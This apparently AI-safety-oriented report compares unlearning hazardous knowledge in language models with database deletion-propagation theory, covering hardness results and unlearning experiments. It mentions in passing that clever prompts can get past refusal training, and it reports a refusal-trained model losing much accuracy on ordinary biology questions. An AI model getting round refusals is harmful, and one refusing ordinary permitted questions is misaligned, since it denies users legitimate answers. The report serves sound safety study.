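# Minimizing collateral damage when removing hazardous knowledge from language models: what database deletion theory shows

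## What is the problem, and what do databases have to do with it?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are interested in it because some of what these models learn from their training text could help a person cause serious harm. It is hard to remove that knowledge without also losing other knowledge. Database theorists have studied a similar problem, called deletion propagation, since 1982. The problem is to choose which stored records to delete so that a database stops returning one particular answer and loses as little else as possible.

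### What unlearning does, and why harmless knowledge suffers

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) traces unlearning to European and Californian privacy laws, which give people a right to demand the deletion of their data. In the ideal it describes, the model is retrained from scratch without the person's record. An unlearning method tries to reach the same result, or something close to it, with less work. If the "model" is only the sum of a list of numbers, a number can be removed with one subtraction. Nobody has such a subtraction for a language model, because training spreads the influence of each document across billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Retraining at that scale is typically impractical (Su, Shah and Le, 2026, *PreUnlearn*).

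*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) describes what developers want from unlearning in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. The developer supplies examples of the knowledge to remove, and the model should then show no trace of it while performing as well as before on everything unrelated. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous questions, but the knowledge remains in the model, and a cleverly worded prompt can get past the refusal.

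Barez and colleagues doubt that unlearning can deliver all that safety requires. They consider privacy its most viable use, since the target is a specific, identifiable piece of data. A dangerous capability is harder to define, and a model may rebuild it by combining harmless facts it still has.

Most unlearning methods use two collections of text: a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which contains knowledge to keep. Ordinary training measures how badly the model predicts a passage (the loss) and adjusts the parameters to lower it. Gradient ascent, the crudest unlearning method, instead adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on the forget set. Many other methods also penalize changes in the model's behaviour on the retain set.

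The problem is that the same parameters serve many purposes. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), standard methods work well when the target is separate from everything else, like the biographies of invented authors in one common test. In dual-use fields, where the same knowledge has harmful and beneficial applications, these methods alter internal structure that related harmless tasks also rely on. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, attribute this to shared vocabulary, concepts and causal structure.

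The knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep may even involve the same concept. In the *ConceptGuard* (2026) benchmark, the forget set contains harmful uses of a concept and the retain set contains benign uses of the same concept, so the two sets can't be separated by topic.

Su and colleagues measured how far the damage spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and ran three unlearning methods on two open models. After each run they tested the model on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about different topics. The average damage decreased in that order for every combination of model and method.

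Gradient ascent also lowered one model's accuracy on a multiple-choice quiz, by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 points on other material from the same topic and 2.9 points on other topics. For every ten points lost on the forget set, the model lost about four on the rest of the topic and three on unrelated topics.

Those figures are probably worse than usual, because gradient ascent does nothing to protect the retain set. The other two methods disturbed the models far less, both on the target and elsewhere. The passages were also ordinary encyclopedia text, not hazardous material. Still, the collateral damage followed the pattern that worries developers. It was greatest for adjacent knowledge (harmless knowledge close in subject to the target) and smaller, but still present, for more distant knowledge.

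### Users, groups and files

A relational database stores facts in tables. Each row, or tuple, is one fact, and the tables together are called the source. People mostly access the source through queries, which are fixed rules for computing answers from it. The set of all answers to a query is called a view.

Buneman, Khanna and Tan took the standard example in *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views* (2002) from Cui and Widom. Users belong to groups, and groups have permission to open files. A user can open a file if they belong to at least one group that has permission to open it.

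Suppose a small choir has two members, Ana and Ben. The first table lists the groups each person belongs to: (Ana, committee), (Ana, singers) and (Ben, singers). The second lists the files each group can open: (committee, budget), (singers, budget) and (singers, songbook). The query joins the tables where the groups match, then drops the group column, which is called projection. Queries built from joins and optional projection are called conjunctive queries. The view has four answers because Ana and Ben can each open both files.

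Now suppose the choir wants to stop Ana from opening the budget. It has to delete something from the source, because if it only deleted (Ana, budget) from the view, the next run of the query would bring it back. A witness is a minimal set of source tuples that together produce an answer, and this answer has two. The committee witness is (Ana, committee) and (committee, budget), and the singers witness is (Ana, singers) and (singers, budget). Ana keeps access as long as either witness is intact, so the choir must break both. Deleting one tuple from each is enough, which gives the choir four options.

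| Tuples deleted | Other access lost | Other access lost if Ben is also on the committee |
|---|---|---|
| (Ana, committee), (Ana, singers) | Ana: songbook | Ana: songbook |
| (Ana, committee), (singers, budget) | Ben: budget | none |
| (committee, budget), (Ana, singers) | Ana: songbook | Ana: songbook |
| (committee, budget), (singers, budget) | Ben: budget | Ben: budget |

With the original tables, every choice also takes some other access away from someone. If Ben is on the committee as well, the second choice no longer does this, because he has another route to the budget. Ben's membership isn't part of either of Ana's witnesses, but it determines whether her access can be removed without side effects, so nobody can pick the best deletion by looking at the target alone.

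This is easy to get wrong by hand. The choir's tables follow the pattern of a worked example in Roy's lecture slides, *Why-Not (Data-based) + Deletion Propagation*. The slides list three answers, but the tables give four. The slides omit the counterpart of Ben's access to the budget, and without it the second deletion wrongly appears to have no side effects.

A real file system might let an administrator add a rule that blocks Ana by name, but deletion propagation allows only deleting stored facts. This makes it closer to unlearning than to refusal, which blocks access but leaves the links in place.

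### From clean deletions to least damage

The question grew out of the broader view-update problem, which is to work out what change to the stored tables would produce the change a user requests to a view. Masunaga, in *A Relational Database View Update Translation Mechanism* (1984), credits Codd with first reporting this problem in 1974. Dayal and Bernstein (1978), in *On the Updatability of Relational Views*, set out to prove when a correct change exists and concluded that it seldom does, even less often than intuition might suggest. Makhija and Gatterbauer (2024), in *Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?*, date deletion propagation from Dayal and Bernstein's next paper on the subject, published in 1982.

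Masunaga reduces Dayal and Bernstein's conditions to three. The view must change exactly as the user requested and in no other way, the stored tables must not change more than necessary, and there must be only one way to change them. For deletions, the first condition requires what Dayal and Bernstein named a clean source, meaning source tuples whose deletion removes the unwanted answer from the view and leaves every other answer unchanged.

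The rival approach of the time, from Bancilhon and Spyratos's *Update Semantics of Relational Views*, was even stricter because it also protected the part of the database outside the view. In *Updating XML Views Published over Relational Databases*, Wang, Rundensteiner and Mani (2005) consider that too restrictive to be practical.

Masunaga objected to the third condition. A parts dealer might have one table of suppliers and the parts they supply, and another of parts and the customers who buy them. Suppose a user deletes from the joined view every row in which two particular suppliers provide a certain part. The dealer could carry this out by deleting the supplier records, the customer records or both. All three options satisfy the first two conditions, but deleting the supplier records means that the suppliers have dropped the part, while deleting the customer records means that the customers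 have stopped buying it. Dayal and Bernstein would reject the request as ambiguous. Masunaga would choose between the options using further information about what the data mean, asking the user if necessary.

In these schemes a deletion was either acceptable or not. Cui and Widom's 2001 algorithm still searched for an exact deletion, one with no side effects, whenever one was possible. Buneman, Khanna and Tan compared deletions by how much damage they do, so that when no exact deletion exists, the goal is to find the least damaging one. Damage can mean either the stored tuples deleted or the other answers lost. This approach is more realistic because losing other answers is often necessary, as Kimelfeld, Vondrák and Williams remark in *Maximizing conjunctive views in deletion propagation*.

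It also extended the problem to uses well beyond file permissions. Makhija and Gatterbauer describe an airline that wants to cancel enough flights to cut its costs by at least 2%, while losing as few as possible of its connections with at most one stopover.

### What "hard" means

Buneman and colleagues also studied how much computation the search takes. For the users, groups and files query, they proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether one user's access to one file can be revoked without losing any other access.

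The choir had two witnesses of two tuples each, so there were four deletions to compare. If thirty groups linked Ana to the budget, there would be 2<sup>30</sup> deletions, a little over a billion. Sixty groups would give about a billion billion. But a problem with many candidates is not necessarily hard. Route planners use methods that find the shortest way across a country while skipping nearly all the possible routes.

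Computer scientists usually consider a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or the cube. If the number of steps grows with the square, a database twice as large takes about four times as long. The work of trying every candidate grows much faster, because each additional group linking Ana to the budget doubles the number of candidates.

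An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, a large class that includes many scheduling, packing and logic problems. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, and nobody has found such a method. Theorists usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing how to rewrite any instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new one. In this case, the rewritten instance is a pair of tables and an unwanted answer, and finding the clean deletion would solve the original problem.

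The result applies only to methods that must work on every possible database, and many particular databases are easy, including the choir's. It also depends on the query. Makhija and Gatterbauer note that deletion propagation is hard in general but solvable in polynomial time for certain queries, and much of the theory since 2002 has tried to identify those queries.

When finding the best solution would take too long, a reasonably good one may be enough. An approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time and guarantees that the quantity being minimized is at most some multiple of its lowest possible value. The usual textbook example is the set-cover problem, which also appears in deletion theory. The task is to pick as few as possible of many overlapping sets so that together they contain every element. At each step, the greedy method picks the set that adds the most new elements. It may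 pick more sets than necessary, but only by a factor that grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of elements.

A guarantee of this kind doesn't help when the smallest possible loss may be zero, because three times zero is still zero. An algorithm guaranteed to lose at most three times the minimum would have to find a lossless deletion whenever one existed. Buneman and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. The same argument applies to any other multiple.

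### The correspondence with language models

Unlearning and deletion propagation both start from one unwanted answer that may have several supports, some of which also support other answers. The table lists the corresponding terms.

| In a database | In the choir | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source: the stored tuples | Memberships and group permissions | Facts the model has absorbed in training |
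| View: all answers to the query | Who can open which file | Everything the model can answer or infer |
| Target: the answer to remove | Ana opens the budget | The dangerous answer |
| Witness: a minimal set of tuples that produces an answer | One group that links Ana to the budget | A minimal set of facts from which the dangerous answer follows |
| Side effects: other answers lost | Ben loses the budget | Harmless answers the model can no longer give |

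In database terms, when Barez and colleagues worry about harmless facts recombining, they are worrying about a second witness. Taking Ana off the committee does nothing while the singers can still open the budget. Likewise, deleting a dangerous fact from a model may do little if the model can work it out from what is left.

The last column is this report's own analogy, which neither field has established. The theorems are about tables and queries, while the evidence on language models comes from experiments. A developer has no list of the facts inside a model and no written query that turns them into answers, so the hardness results may not carry over. This report returns to that question after covering the theorems and the experiments.

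## Should damage be counted by what is deleted or by what is lost?

The deletion that removes the fewest stored tuples can be a poor choice if damage is counted by the other answers lost, and vice versa.

### Two costs

Let D be the source, Q the query and Q(D) the view. Someone wants the answer t to disappear, so they choose a set T of source tuples to delete. The deletion works if t is not in Q(D \ T), the view computed from what remains. Buneman and colleagues defined two goals for choosing among the sets that work:

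- Minimize the source side effect, |T|, which is the number of tuples deleted.
- Minimize the view side effect, |Q(D)| − |Q(D \ T)| − 1, which is the number of answers lost apart from t.

The second formula works because a conjunctive query never gains answers when its tables shrink. Every answer in the new view was also in the old one, so the difference in their sizes is the number of answers lost, and the −1 excludes the target.

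Other authors write the second goal differently. Makhija and Gatterbauer include the target in the loss, which adds one to every total and doesn't change the ranking. Kimelfeld and colleagues maximize the number of answers that remain. This doesn't change which deletion is best, but it changes what an approximation guarantees. Suppose a view has 1,000 answers besides the target and the best deletion loses one of them. An algorithm that loses at most three times the minimum would lose no more than three answers, while one that keeps at least half as many answers as the best deletion could lose 500.

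The "smallest" deletion can mean two things. *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (2015) distinguishes a minimum deletion, which has the fewest tuples, from a minimal one, which stops working if any of its tuples is restored. A minimal deletion can be much larger than a minimum one. Whether damage is counted by tuples deleted or answers lost, it is enough to consider minimal deletions, because restoring a tuple that didn't need to be deleted never loses an answer.

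### Four deletions of the same size

Take two tables, R = {(a,x1), (a,x2), (b,x1)} and S = {(x1,c), (x2,c), (x2,d)}, and the query

Q(x,z) :- R(x,y), S(y,z)

which returns x and z whenever some y links them. This is the users, groups and files query with letters in place of names. Through x1, both a and b reach c. Through x2, a reaches c and d. The view is therefore {(a,c), (a,d), (b,c)}.

The target is (a,c). It has two witnesses, {(a,x1), (x1,c)} and {(a,x2), (x2,c)}, and a minimal deletion takes one tuple from each.

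| Tuples deleted | Source side effect | Answers left | Other answers lost | View side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a,x1), (x2,c) | 2 | (a,d), (b,c) | none | 0 |
| (a,x1), (a,x2) | 2 | (b,c) | (a,d) | 1 |
| (x1,c), (x2,c) | 2 | (a,d) | (b,c) | 1 |
| (x1,c), (a,x2) | 2 | none | (a,d), (b,c) | 2 |

The answer (b,c) needs the tuple (x1,c), and (a,d) needs (a,x2). The deletion in the first row keeps both tuples, and the one in the last row removes both. Counting only deleted tuples gives no reason to prefer the harmless deletion to the one that empties the view.

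### When the two costs conflict

In that example, the deletion that loses the fewest answers also removes the fewest tuples. *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2015) gives a three-table example where this is not true. Deleting one tuple removes the target and another answer, while deleting two other tuples removes only the target.

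The choir can run into the same conflict if it keeps its papers in a cupboard. Suppose Ana belongs to the committee and the singers, Ben belongs to the singers, and both groups have a key to a cupboard that contains only the budget. The three tables list who is in which group, which group has a key to which cupboard, and which cupboard contains which document. The query returns each person with the documents they can reach.

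The choir can stop Ana from reaching the budget by taking it out of the cupboard. This is only one deletion, but it also stops Ben from reaching the budget. The choir could instead take Ana out of both groups, which is two deletions but affects nobody else.

The gap can be arbitrarily large in either direction. If the choir has forty members who can all open the cupboard, the single deletion takes the budget away from 39 other people, while removing Ana from her groups still affects only her. If Ana belongs to ten groups with keys, removing her from all of them takes ten deletions instead of two.

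### Neither cost is harder in general

Buneman and colleagues classified queries by the operations they use and found that each class is either easy for both goals or hard for both. Both goals are easy for queries that only filter and join tables, and NP-hard in general for queries that join and project. But a hard class can also contain easy queries, and for a particular query, one goal can be easy while the other is hard.

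The source side effect is easy to minimize for the two-table query Q(x,z) :- R(x,y), S(y,z). Each witness for (a,c) uses a different value of y, so no tuple belongs to two witnesses, and breaking k witnesses takes a minimum of k deletions. One way to reach that minimum is to delete (a,y) from R for every y that links a to c, and a single pass through the tables is enough to find these tuples.

Yet Buneman and colleagues proved that, for this same query, it is NP-hard to decide whether a lossless deletion exists. There are 2<sup>k</sup> minimal deletions, all with exactly k tuples, so minimizing the answers lost never requires deleting extra tuples. The difficulty is in finding which minimal deletion loses the fewest answers.

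The triangle query reverses the difficulty:

Q() :- R(x,y), S(y,z), T(z,x)

T is a third table. The empty brackets after Q mean that the query returns no values, only yes or no. Suppose R lists which singers work with which pianists, S lists which pianists can use which rooms, and T lists which rooms are open to which singers. The query returns yes if a rehearsal is possible, meaning that some singer works with a pianist who can use a room open to that singer.

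If the answer to a yes-or-no query is yes, that is the only answer in the view, so removing it always has zero view side effect. The choir could empty the whole table of rooms and pianists. But Freire and colleagues proved that minimizing the number of tuples deleted is NP-hard. Unlike in the two-table query, witnesses can overlap. A singer and pianist who work together might have five rooms available, and deleting their tuple would rule out five rehearsals at once. The choir has to find the fewest tuples that together rule out every rehearsal.

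### Unavoidable damage

How hard a deletion is to find does not determine how much damage it does. Let R = {(a,y), (b,y)} and S = {(y,c), (y,d)}, where y is now a fixed value. Joining the tables without dropping any columns gives a view with four answers: (a,y,c), (a,y,d), (b,y,c) and (b,y,d).

The target (a,y,c) has only one witness, {(a,y), (y,c)}. Deleting (a,y) also loses (a,y,d), and deleting (y,c) also loses (b,y,c). The best deletion therefore loses exactly one other answer, and finding it only requires comparing two options. Buneman and colleagues showed that the best deletion is this easy to find for every join without projection. Each answer has one witness with one tuple from each table, so it is enough to count how many other answers depend on each of those tuples and delete the tuple with the lowest count.

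The unavoidable loss can be large. If y linked a and 200 other values in R to c and 300 other values in S, then deleting (a,y) would lose 300 other answers and deleting (y,c) would lose 200. The minimum loss of 200 is easy to find, but no amount of computing would reduce it.

Whether collateral loss is avoidable can also depend on which answer is deleted from a database. *Causes for Query Answers from Databases* (2016) gives an example in which users open files through groups. Tom can open file f3 only through one group. Removing him from the group also ends his access to another file, and removing f3 from the group also ends John's access to f3. But removing Joe from his group ends his access to file f1 with no other loss.

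If sixty groups link Ana to the budget, a lossless deletion may exist, but no known efficient method is certain to find it.

A better algorithm might find a less damaging set of deletions if one exists. When every choice loses something valuable, the only options are to accept the loss, leave the target in place, or change how the facts are stored. By analogy, harm to adjacent knowledge after unlearning doesn't by itself show that the developer used a bad method.

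### The case for counting lost answers

People who use a model notice the answers it no longer gives, whether or not anyone removed a fact. Refusal training, for example, isn't meant to delete any facts, so it should do no damage if damage is counted by deletions.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to refuse hazardous biology questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 79.2% to 1.9%, but its average accuracy on ordinary questions about biology, virology and subjects outside science and technology also fell, from 79.7% to 47.9%. They compared this with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal representation of hazardous text towards random noise. RMU left hazardous accuracy at 22.9%, about what guessing would give, and ordinary accuracy at 72.7%. Refusal training isn't meant to delete any knowledge, but here it took away far more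 correct answers to ordinary questions than RMU did.

The same pattern appeared, but less strongly, when the model had to write its own answers. After refusal training, it answered 21.7% of the virology questions correctly, down from 34.3%, and refused almost half of them. After RMU, it answered 24.7% correctly and refused none.

Deletion propagation compares losses only among deletions that remove the target completely, whereas removal from a model is usually partial. A method that barely touches the target will probably do little damage elsewhere, so the loss has to be judged against how much the model forgot. Lee and colleagues combine the share of hazardous accuracy removed with the share of virology accuracy kept. Su and colleagues divide the rise in the model's prediction error on other text by the rise on the forget set. A ratio near 0 means that the error rose much less on the other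 text than on the forget set, and a ratio of 1 means that it rose equally on both.

### The case for counting deletions

The main problem with counting lost answers is that someone must decide which answers count. In a database, a written query specifies them. A language model's users can ask about anything, so developers can test only a sample of questions and will miss any damage outside it. In the extreme case of the rehearsal query, the choir could delete every fact about rooms and pianists with no damage counted, because the view records only whether a rehearsal is possible. Limiting the number of deletions gives some protection to uses that nobody thought to test.

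Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* that database deletion guarantees often apply only to a declared set of views or types of query. Someone has to update that list as people begin to ask new kinds of questions.

They also describe a risk that extra deletions reveal information about the deleted value, which neither measure of damage counts. In their example, a company deletes an employee's salary band, then considers deleting the employee's team and job title too, because an observer could infer the band from them. If team and title predict salary only in the higher bands, deleting them suggests to the observer that the missing salary was high.

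A plain count of deletions wrongly treats every fact as equally valuable. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, on the assumption that facts held with more confidence are worth more. For chosen target facts about Harry Potter characters, the method searches each model for supporting paths, which are chains of other facts from which the model could infer the target. It then unlearns the target and the set of supporting facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every path found. Confidence is a rough substitute for usefulness, since a model can be less confident in a fact its users need than in one nobody asks about.

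Wang and colleagues chose which facts to remove by how much they would delete, then measured what was lost. For each target, they checked whether the model still gave the same answers about 30 nearby facts. In all ten combinations of model and unlearning method, removing the set that required the least deletion changed fewer of these answers than removing every supporting fact. In nine of the ten, it also weakened the supporting paths less. Deleting less was therefore a useful guide to doing less harm in these experiments, but the cupboard example shows that the smallest deletion doesn't always cause the smallest loss.

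### Counting stored facts as answers

The nearby facts in that test exclude all the supporting facts, including those the method deliberately removed. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) make a similar exclusion in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. One of their invented families includes Camila Flores, her husband Xavier Ross and Xavier's son Wyatt. To stop a model from deducing that Wyatt is Camila's child, an unlearning method must remove that fact and also either the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father or the fact that Xavier is Camila's husband.

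Wu and colleagues measure accuracy on the facts outside a minimal set of this kind, so removing exactly a minimal set always gets a perfect score. They call a set minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. A minimal set of ten facts therefore scores as well as a minimal set of two.

That makes sense as a test of whether a method removes more than it needs to, but it leaves out some of the damage, because a user might well want to know who Wyatt's father is. Database users may see only the view, so they may not miss a deleted tuple. But a language model can answer questions about its stored facts directly, so it loses an answer with every fact it forgets.

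Makhija and Gatterbauer's general definition of deletion propagation offers a way to count both stored facts that are deleted and answers that are lost. They treat the source side effect as a view side effect for queries that return the stored tables unchanged. A developer could therefore define one view that contains both the stored facts and the answers derived from them, and count everything that disappears except the target. For the four deletions in the table above, the totals would be 2, 3, 3 and 4. For the forty-member choir, the total would be 40 for taking the budget out of the cupboard and 2 for taking Ana out of her two groups.

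This is probably the better measure for hazardous knowledge, since it counts both what users lose and the facts deleted. It still depends on a list of questions, so a developer who doubts the list has reason to prefer smaller deletions. The same general definition also lets the developer require that particular answers survive. In the four-deletion example, protecting (b,c) would rule out both deletions that remove (x1,c).

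The list also has to include knowledge that makes the model safer. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities may fail to recognize and avoid them in new settings. They also note that a security professional may need information that would be dangerous in other hands. Deletion propagation can't represent this difference between users, because it classifies each answer as a target or not regardless of who is asking.

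Finally, a developer who wants to remove a body of hazardous knowledge has many targets. *Multituple deletion propagation*, by Kimelfeld, Vondràk and Woodruff, studies this problem for databases. If (a,d) in the worked example is hazardous as well as (a,c), deleting (a,x1) and (a,x2) removes both targets and loses nothing else. A developer who had already removed (a,c), using the deletion that was lossless at the time, would have to delete a third tuple to remove (a,d). Choosing the deletions for all the targets together is better because an answer that counts as damage for one target may be another target.

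## When can an answer be removed without losing others?

A lossless deletion removes only the target from the view. Whether one exists is easy to decide for some queries and NP-hard for others.

### Four combinations of operations

Buneman and colleagues classified queries by the operations they combine. Besides joins and projection, these operations include selection, which keeps only the rows that meet a condition, and union, which pools the answers of several queries.

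| Operations the query may use | Deciding whether a lossless deletion exists |
|---|---|
| Selection, projection and union | Polynomial time |
| Selection and join | Polynomial time |
| Projection and join | NP-hard |
| Join and union | NP-hard |

Without a join, each witness is a single tuple, so the only way to remove the target is to delete every tuple that produces it. In Buneman and colleagues' setting, this never loses another answer. *On the Complexity of View Update Analysis* (Cong, Fan and colleagues, 2012) also lets queries rename columns, so one row can produce two answers. Suppose the choir has a table of duets, each with a singer and a pianist, and publishes a list of everyone in either column. Taking Ana off the list means deleting all her duets, which also removes any pianist who plays only with her. There is still only one possible deletion, so checking it for side effects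 is quick.

With selection and join but no projection, each answer has one witness, and it is enough to compare the tuples in it.

Projection and join are hard together because projection can give an answer many witnesses, and a join means each one can be broken in several ways. A union can also give an answer many witnesses, one from each of the queries it pools. The hardness proof for projection and join uses a fixed query over only two tables, and only the data grow. For join and union, however, Buneman and colleagues needed a query that gets longer as the problem gets bigger. If the union is fixed, an answer has at most one witness from each pooled query, so the number of minimal deletions has a fixed limit and a computer can try them all.

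### Turning a logic puzzle into a choir

Buneman and colleagues proved the result for projection and join by starting from monotone 3SAT, a logic problem that Gold had proved NP-hard. The problem is to decide whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause names three variables and requires either that at least one of them is true or that at least one is false.

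The proof rewrites the variables and clauses as users, groups and files. In terms of the choir, it goes like this:

1. Create a group for each variable. Ana belongs to every group, and every group can open the budget.
2. For each clause that demands a true variable, add a new member who belongs to the three groups in the clause.
3. For each clause that demands a false variable, add a new file that the three groups in the clause can open.

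The target is Ana's access to the budget. For each group, the choir must either take Ana out of the group or stop the group from opening the budget. The first choice means the group's variable is true, and the second means it is false.

Consider an example with four variables, each representing a group: sopranos, altos, tenors and basses. The example has two clauses. The first is true if at least one of sopranos, altos or tenors is true, so Ben joins those three groups. The second is true if at least one of altos, tenors or basses is false, so those three groups can open the songbook.

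Ben keeps the budget as long as at least one of his groups can still open it, which means that at least one of his three variables is true. Ana keeps the songbook as long as she stays in at least one group that can open it, which means that at least one of those three variables is false. Here are three of the sixteen possible choices:

| Groups Ana leaves (true) | Groups that lose the budget (false) | Other access lost |
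|---|---|---|
| All four | None | Ana: songbook |
| None | All four | Ben: budget |
| Sopranos | Altos, tenors, basses | None |

Twelve of the sixteen choices satisfy both clauses, and each gives a lossless deletion. Ben always keeps his access to the songbook, because it doesn't depend on Ana's memberships or on anyone's permission to open the budget.

The translation also works in reverse, turning any lossless deletion into a solution to the puzzle. The deletion must break Ana's link to the budget through every group. If it deletes both tuples for a group, we can restore one without bringing the target back. Each variable then has exactly one value, and these values satisfy every clause because nobody has lost any other access. A fast method for finding lossless deletions would therefore also solve monotone 3SAT quickly. The tables need two tuples for each variable and three for each clause,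 so a puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs 1,400 tuples.

The original choir of two groups was a puzzle of this kind with shorter clauses. Ben belonged only to the singers, so "singers" had to be true. Only the singers could open the songbook, so "singers" also had to be false. No choice could satisfy both clauses. When Ben joined the committee, his clause weakened to "singers or committee is true", which made a lossless deletion possible.

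The construction also rules out approximating the least damage to within any fixed multiple. When the puzzle has a solution, the least damage is zero, so an approximation algorithm would have to find a deletion that loses no other answers.

Allowing a fixed number of extra losses doesn't make the problem easier either. Suppose each new member and each new file has a thousand identical copies. The deletion still loses no other answers if the puzzle has a solution, but it now loses at least 1,000 if there is no solution, because all copies of a failed clause fail together. An algorithm that lost at most 999 answers more than the minimum would therefore reveal whether the puzzle has a solution.

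The same difficulty arises when asking which stored facts are responsible for an answer. *Causes for Query Answers from Databases* calls a tuple a view-conditioned cause if deleting it, possibly after other deletions that leave the whole view intact, removes the target and nothing else. The target has such a cause exactly when a lossless deletion exists, so deciding whether it has a cause can be just as hard as deciding whether it can be deleted losslessly.

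### Head domination

The table of operations classifies every query that joins and projects as hard, although many are easy. Kimelfeld and colleagues found the exact boundary between easy and hard for conjunctive queries without self-joins, meaning queries that use each table only once. The boundary is a condition called head domination, which can be checked without seeing the data.

A query's head is the list of columns it returns. Two tables in the query are linked if they share a column that the query drops, and tables linked directly or through other tables form a component. Freire and colleagues explain that a query has head domination if, for each component, a single table in the query contains all the returned columns that appear anywhere in that component.

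The users, groups and files query fails the test:

Q(x,z) :- R(x,y), S(y,z)

The dropped column y links R and S into one component, which contains the returned columns x and z. Of these two columns, R has only x and S has only z.

Now suppose the choir also requires members to sign a confidentiality agreement for each file they open, and T lists who has signed for which file:

Q(x,z) :- R(x,y), S(y,z), T(x,z)

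R and S still form a component with x and z, but T contains both columns, so the query passes. The choir can end Ana's access to the budget by deleting her agreement for it, whatever groups she belongs to. This doesn't affect anyone else's access or Ana's access to other files.

Dropping another column can also make a query easier. If the choir only wants a list of people who can open at least one file, the query is Q(x) :- R(x,y), S(y,z). R contains x, the only column returned, so deleting Ana's memberships removes only her from the list.

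For queries that pass, Kimelfeld and colleagues proved that a simple method always finds a deletion with the smallest loss. They call it the unidimensional algorithm because it deletes from only one table. For each table, it finds the tuples that belong to the target's witnesses and counts how many other answers would disappear if all of those tuples were deleted. It then deletes the tuples it found in the table with the lowest count. A query with three tables gives three options to compare, however many tuples the tables hold.

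Deleting from one table is enough. Different components share no dropped columns, so the target survives as long as every component can still supply its part of the answer. Any deletion that removes the target must therefore stop at least one component from supplying its part, which also removes every other answer with the same values in that component's returned columns. Head domination guarantees that some table contains all those columns. Deleting the target's tuples from that table loses only answers that share those values, so it does no more damage than the original deletion.

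This reasoning does not hold for the users, groups and files query. In the earlier example with four deletions, the unidimensional algorithm would try only deleting (a,x1) and (a,x2) from R, or (x1,c) and (x2,c) from S. Either option loses one other answer. The deletion that loses no other answers removes one tuple from each table, so the algorithm never tries it.

According to Kimelfeld and colleagues, if a query has no self-joins and this simple algorithm doesn't always work for it, then no polynomial-time algorithm does, unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. In *Finding Smallest Witnesses for Conjunctive Queries*, Hu and Sintos (2023) found that head domination also determines how hard it is to approximate another problem, which is to find the smallest part of a database that still gives all the same answers.

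Queries about families often fall outside this classification. To find grandparents, a query looks up a person's parent in the parent table and then looks up that parent's parent in the same table, which is called a self-join. A single tuple can therefore be used in either lookup, and deleting it can break witnesses that use it in either one. *Generalized Deletion Propagation on Counting Conjunctive Query Answers* (2019) notes that self-joins make the problem even harder.

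### Counting the answers that survive

Even when a lossless deletion might exist, a useful approximation is possible if the goal is to maximize the number of answers that survive.

The users, groups and files query shows why. Suppose the target is (a,c). Deleting only from R loses only other answers that start with a, and deleting only from S loses only other answers that end with c. Only the target both starts with a and ends with c, so every other answer survives at least one of the two deletions. If there are 1,000 other answers, the better deletion keeps at least 500. Finding that deletion is easy, even though deciding whether all 1,000 could survive is NP-hard.

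Kimelfeld and colleagues give two approximation algorithms for a wider class called sunflower queries, in which every pair of tables shares the same columns. One keeps at least half as many answers as the best deletion, and the other keeps at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) as many.

The stronger algorithm works by choosing which tuples to keep. In the choir, for each group that links Ana to the budget, it can keep either her membership or the group's budget permission. Each tuple it keeps saves some answers, but other kept tuples may already protect some of the same answers, so the benefit of keeping another tuple never grows as more are kept. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and they already had an algorithm with the 63% guarantee for such choices.

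The guarantee still allows more than a third of the other answers to disappear, even when a lossless deletion exists. A better algorithm might raise the percentage that survives. But Kimelfeld and colleagues proved that, for every query without self-joins on which the unidimensional algorithm fails, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than some constant percentage below 100% unless P = NP. They also found that self-joins can make approximation significantly harder.

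### How keys make the problem easier

Real tables usually follow rules about which values can appear together, and these rules can limit the number of witnesses. A key is a column or set of columns whose values identify a single row. A query is key-preserving if it returns a key for every table it uses. This condition first appeared in *Annotation propagation revisited for key preserving views* (2006).

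Cong and colleagues illustrate it with a database of authors and journals. One table lists the journals each author publishes in, and another lists the topics each journal covers. John publishes in TKDE and TODS. Both cover XML, but only TKDE covers data cubes. A view that combines the tables to pair authors with topics therefore pairs John with both XML and data cubes.

Suppose John doesn't work on XML, so we want to remove the answer linking him to it. That answer has two witnesses, one through each journal, and every way of breaking both also removes at least one other answer. For example, deleting John's two publication records also removes his link to data cubes.

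If the view returns the journal as well as the author and the topic, it becomes key-preserving. Each answer then has only one witness, so there are only two deletions to compare. To remove (John, TKDE, XML), the database owner can delete John's TKDE record, which also loses (John, TKDE, data cubes). The owner can instead delete the record that TKDE covers XML, which also loses the XML answers for Joe and Tom, the other two TKDE authors. The first deletion is better, but it still loses one other answer. A key-preserving view makes the least damaging deletion easy to find, but that deletion may still remove other answers.

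The wider view also changes the deletion request, because the claim that John works on XML now appears as two answers, one for each journal, and correcting the error means removing both. Each of these answers has only one witness, whereas the single answer in the original view had several.

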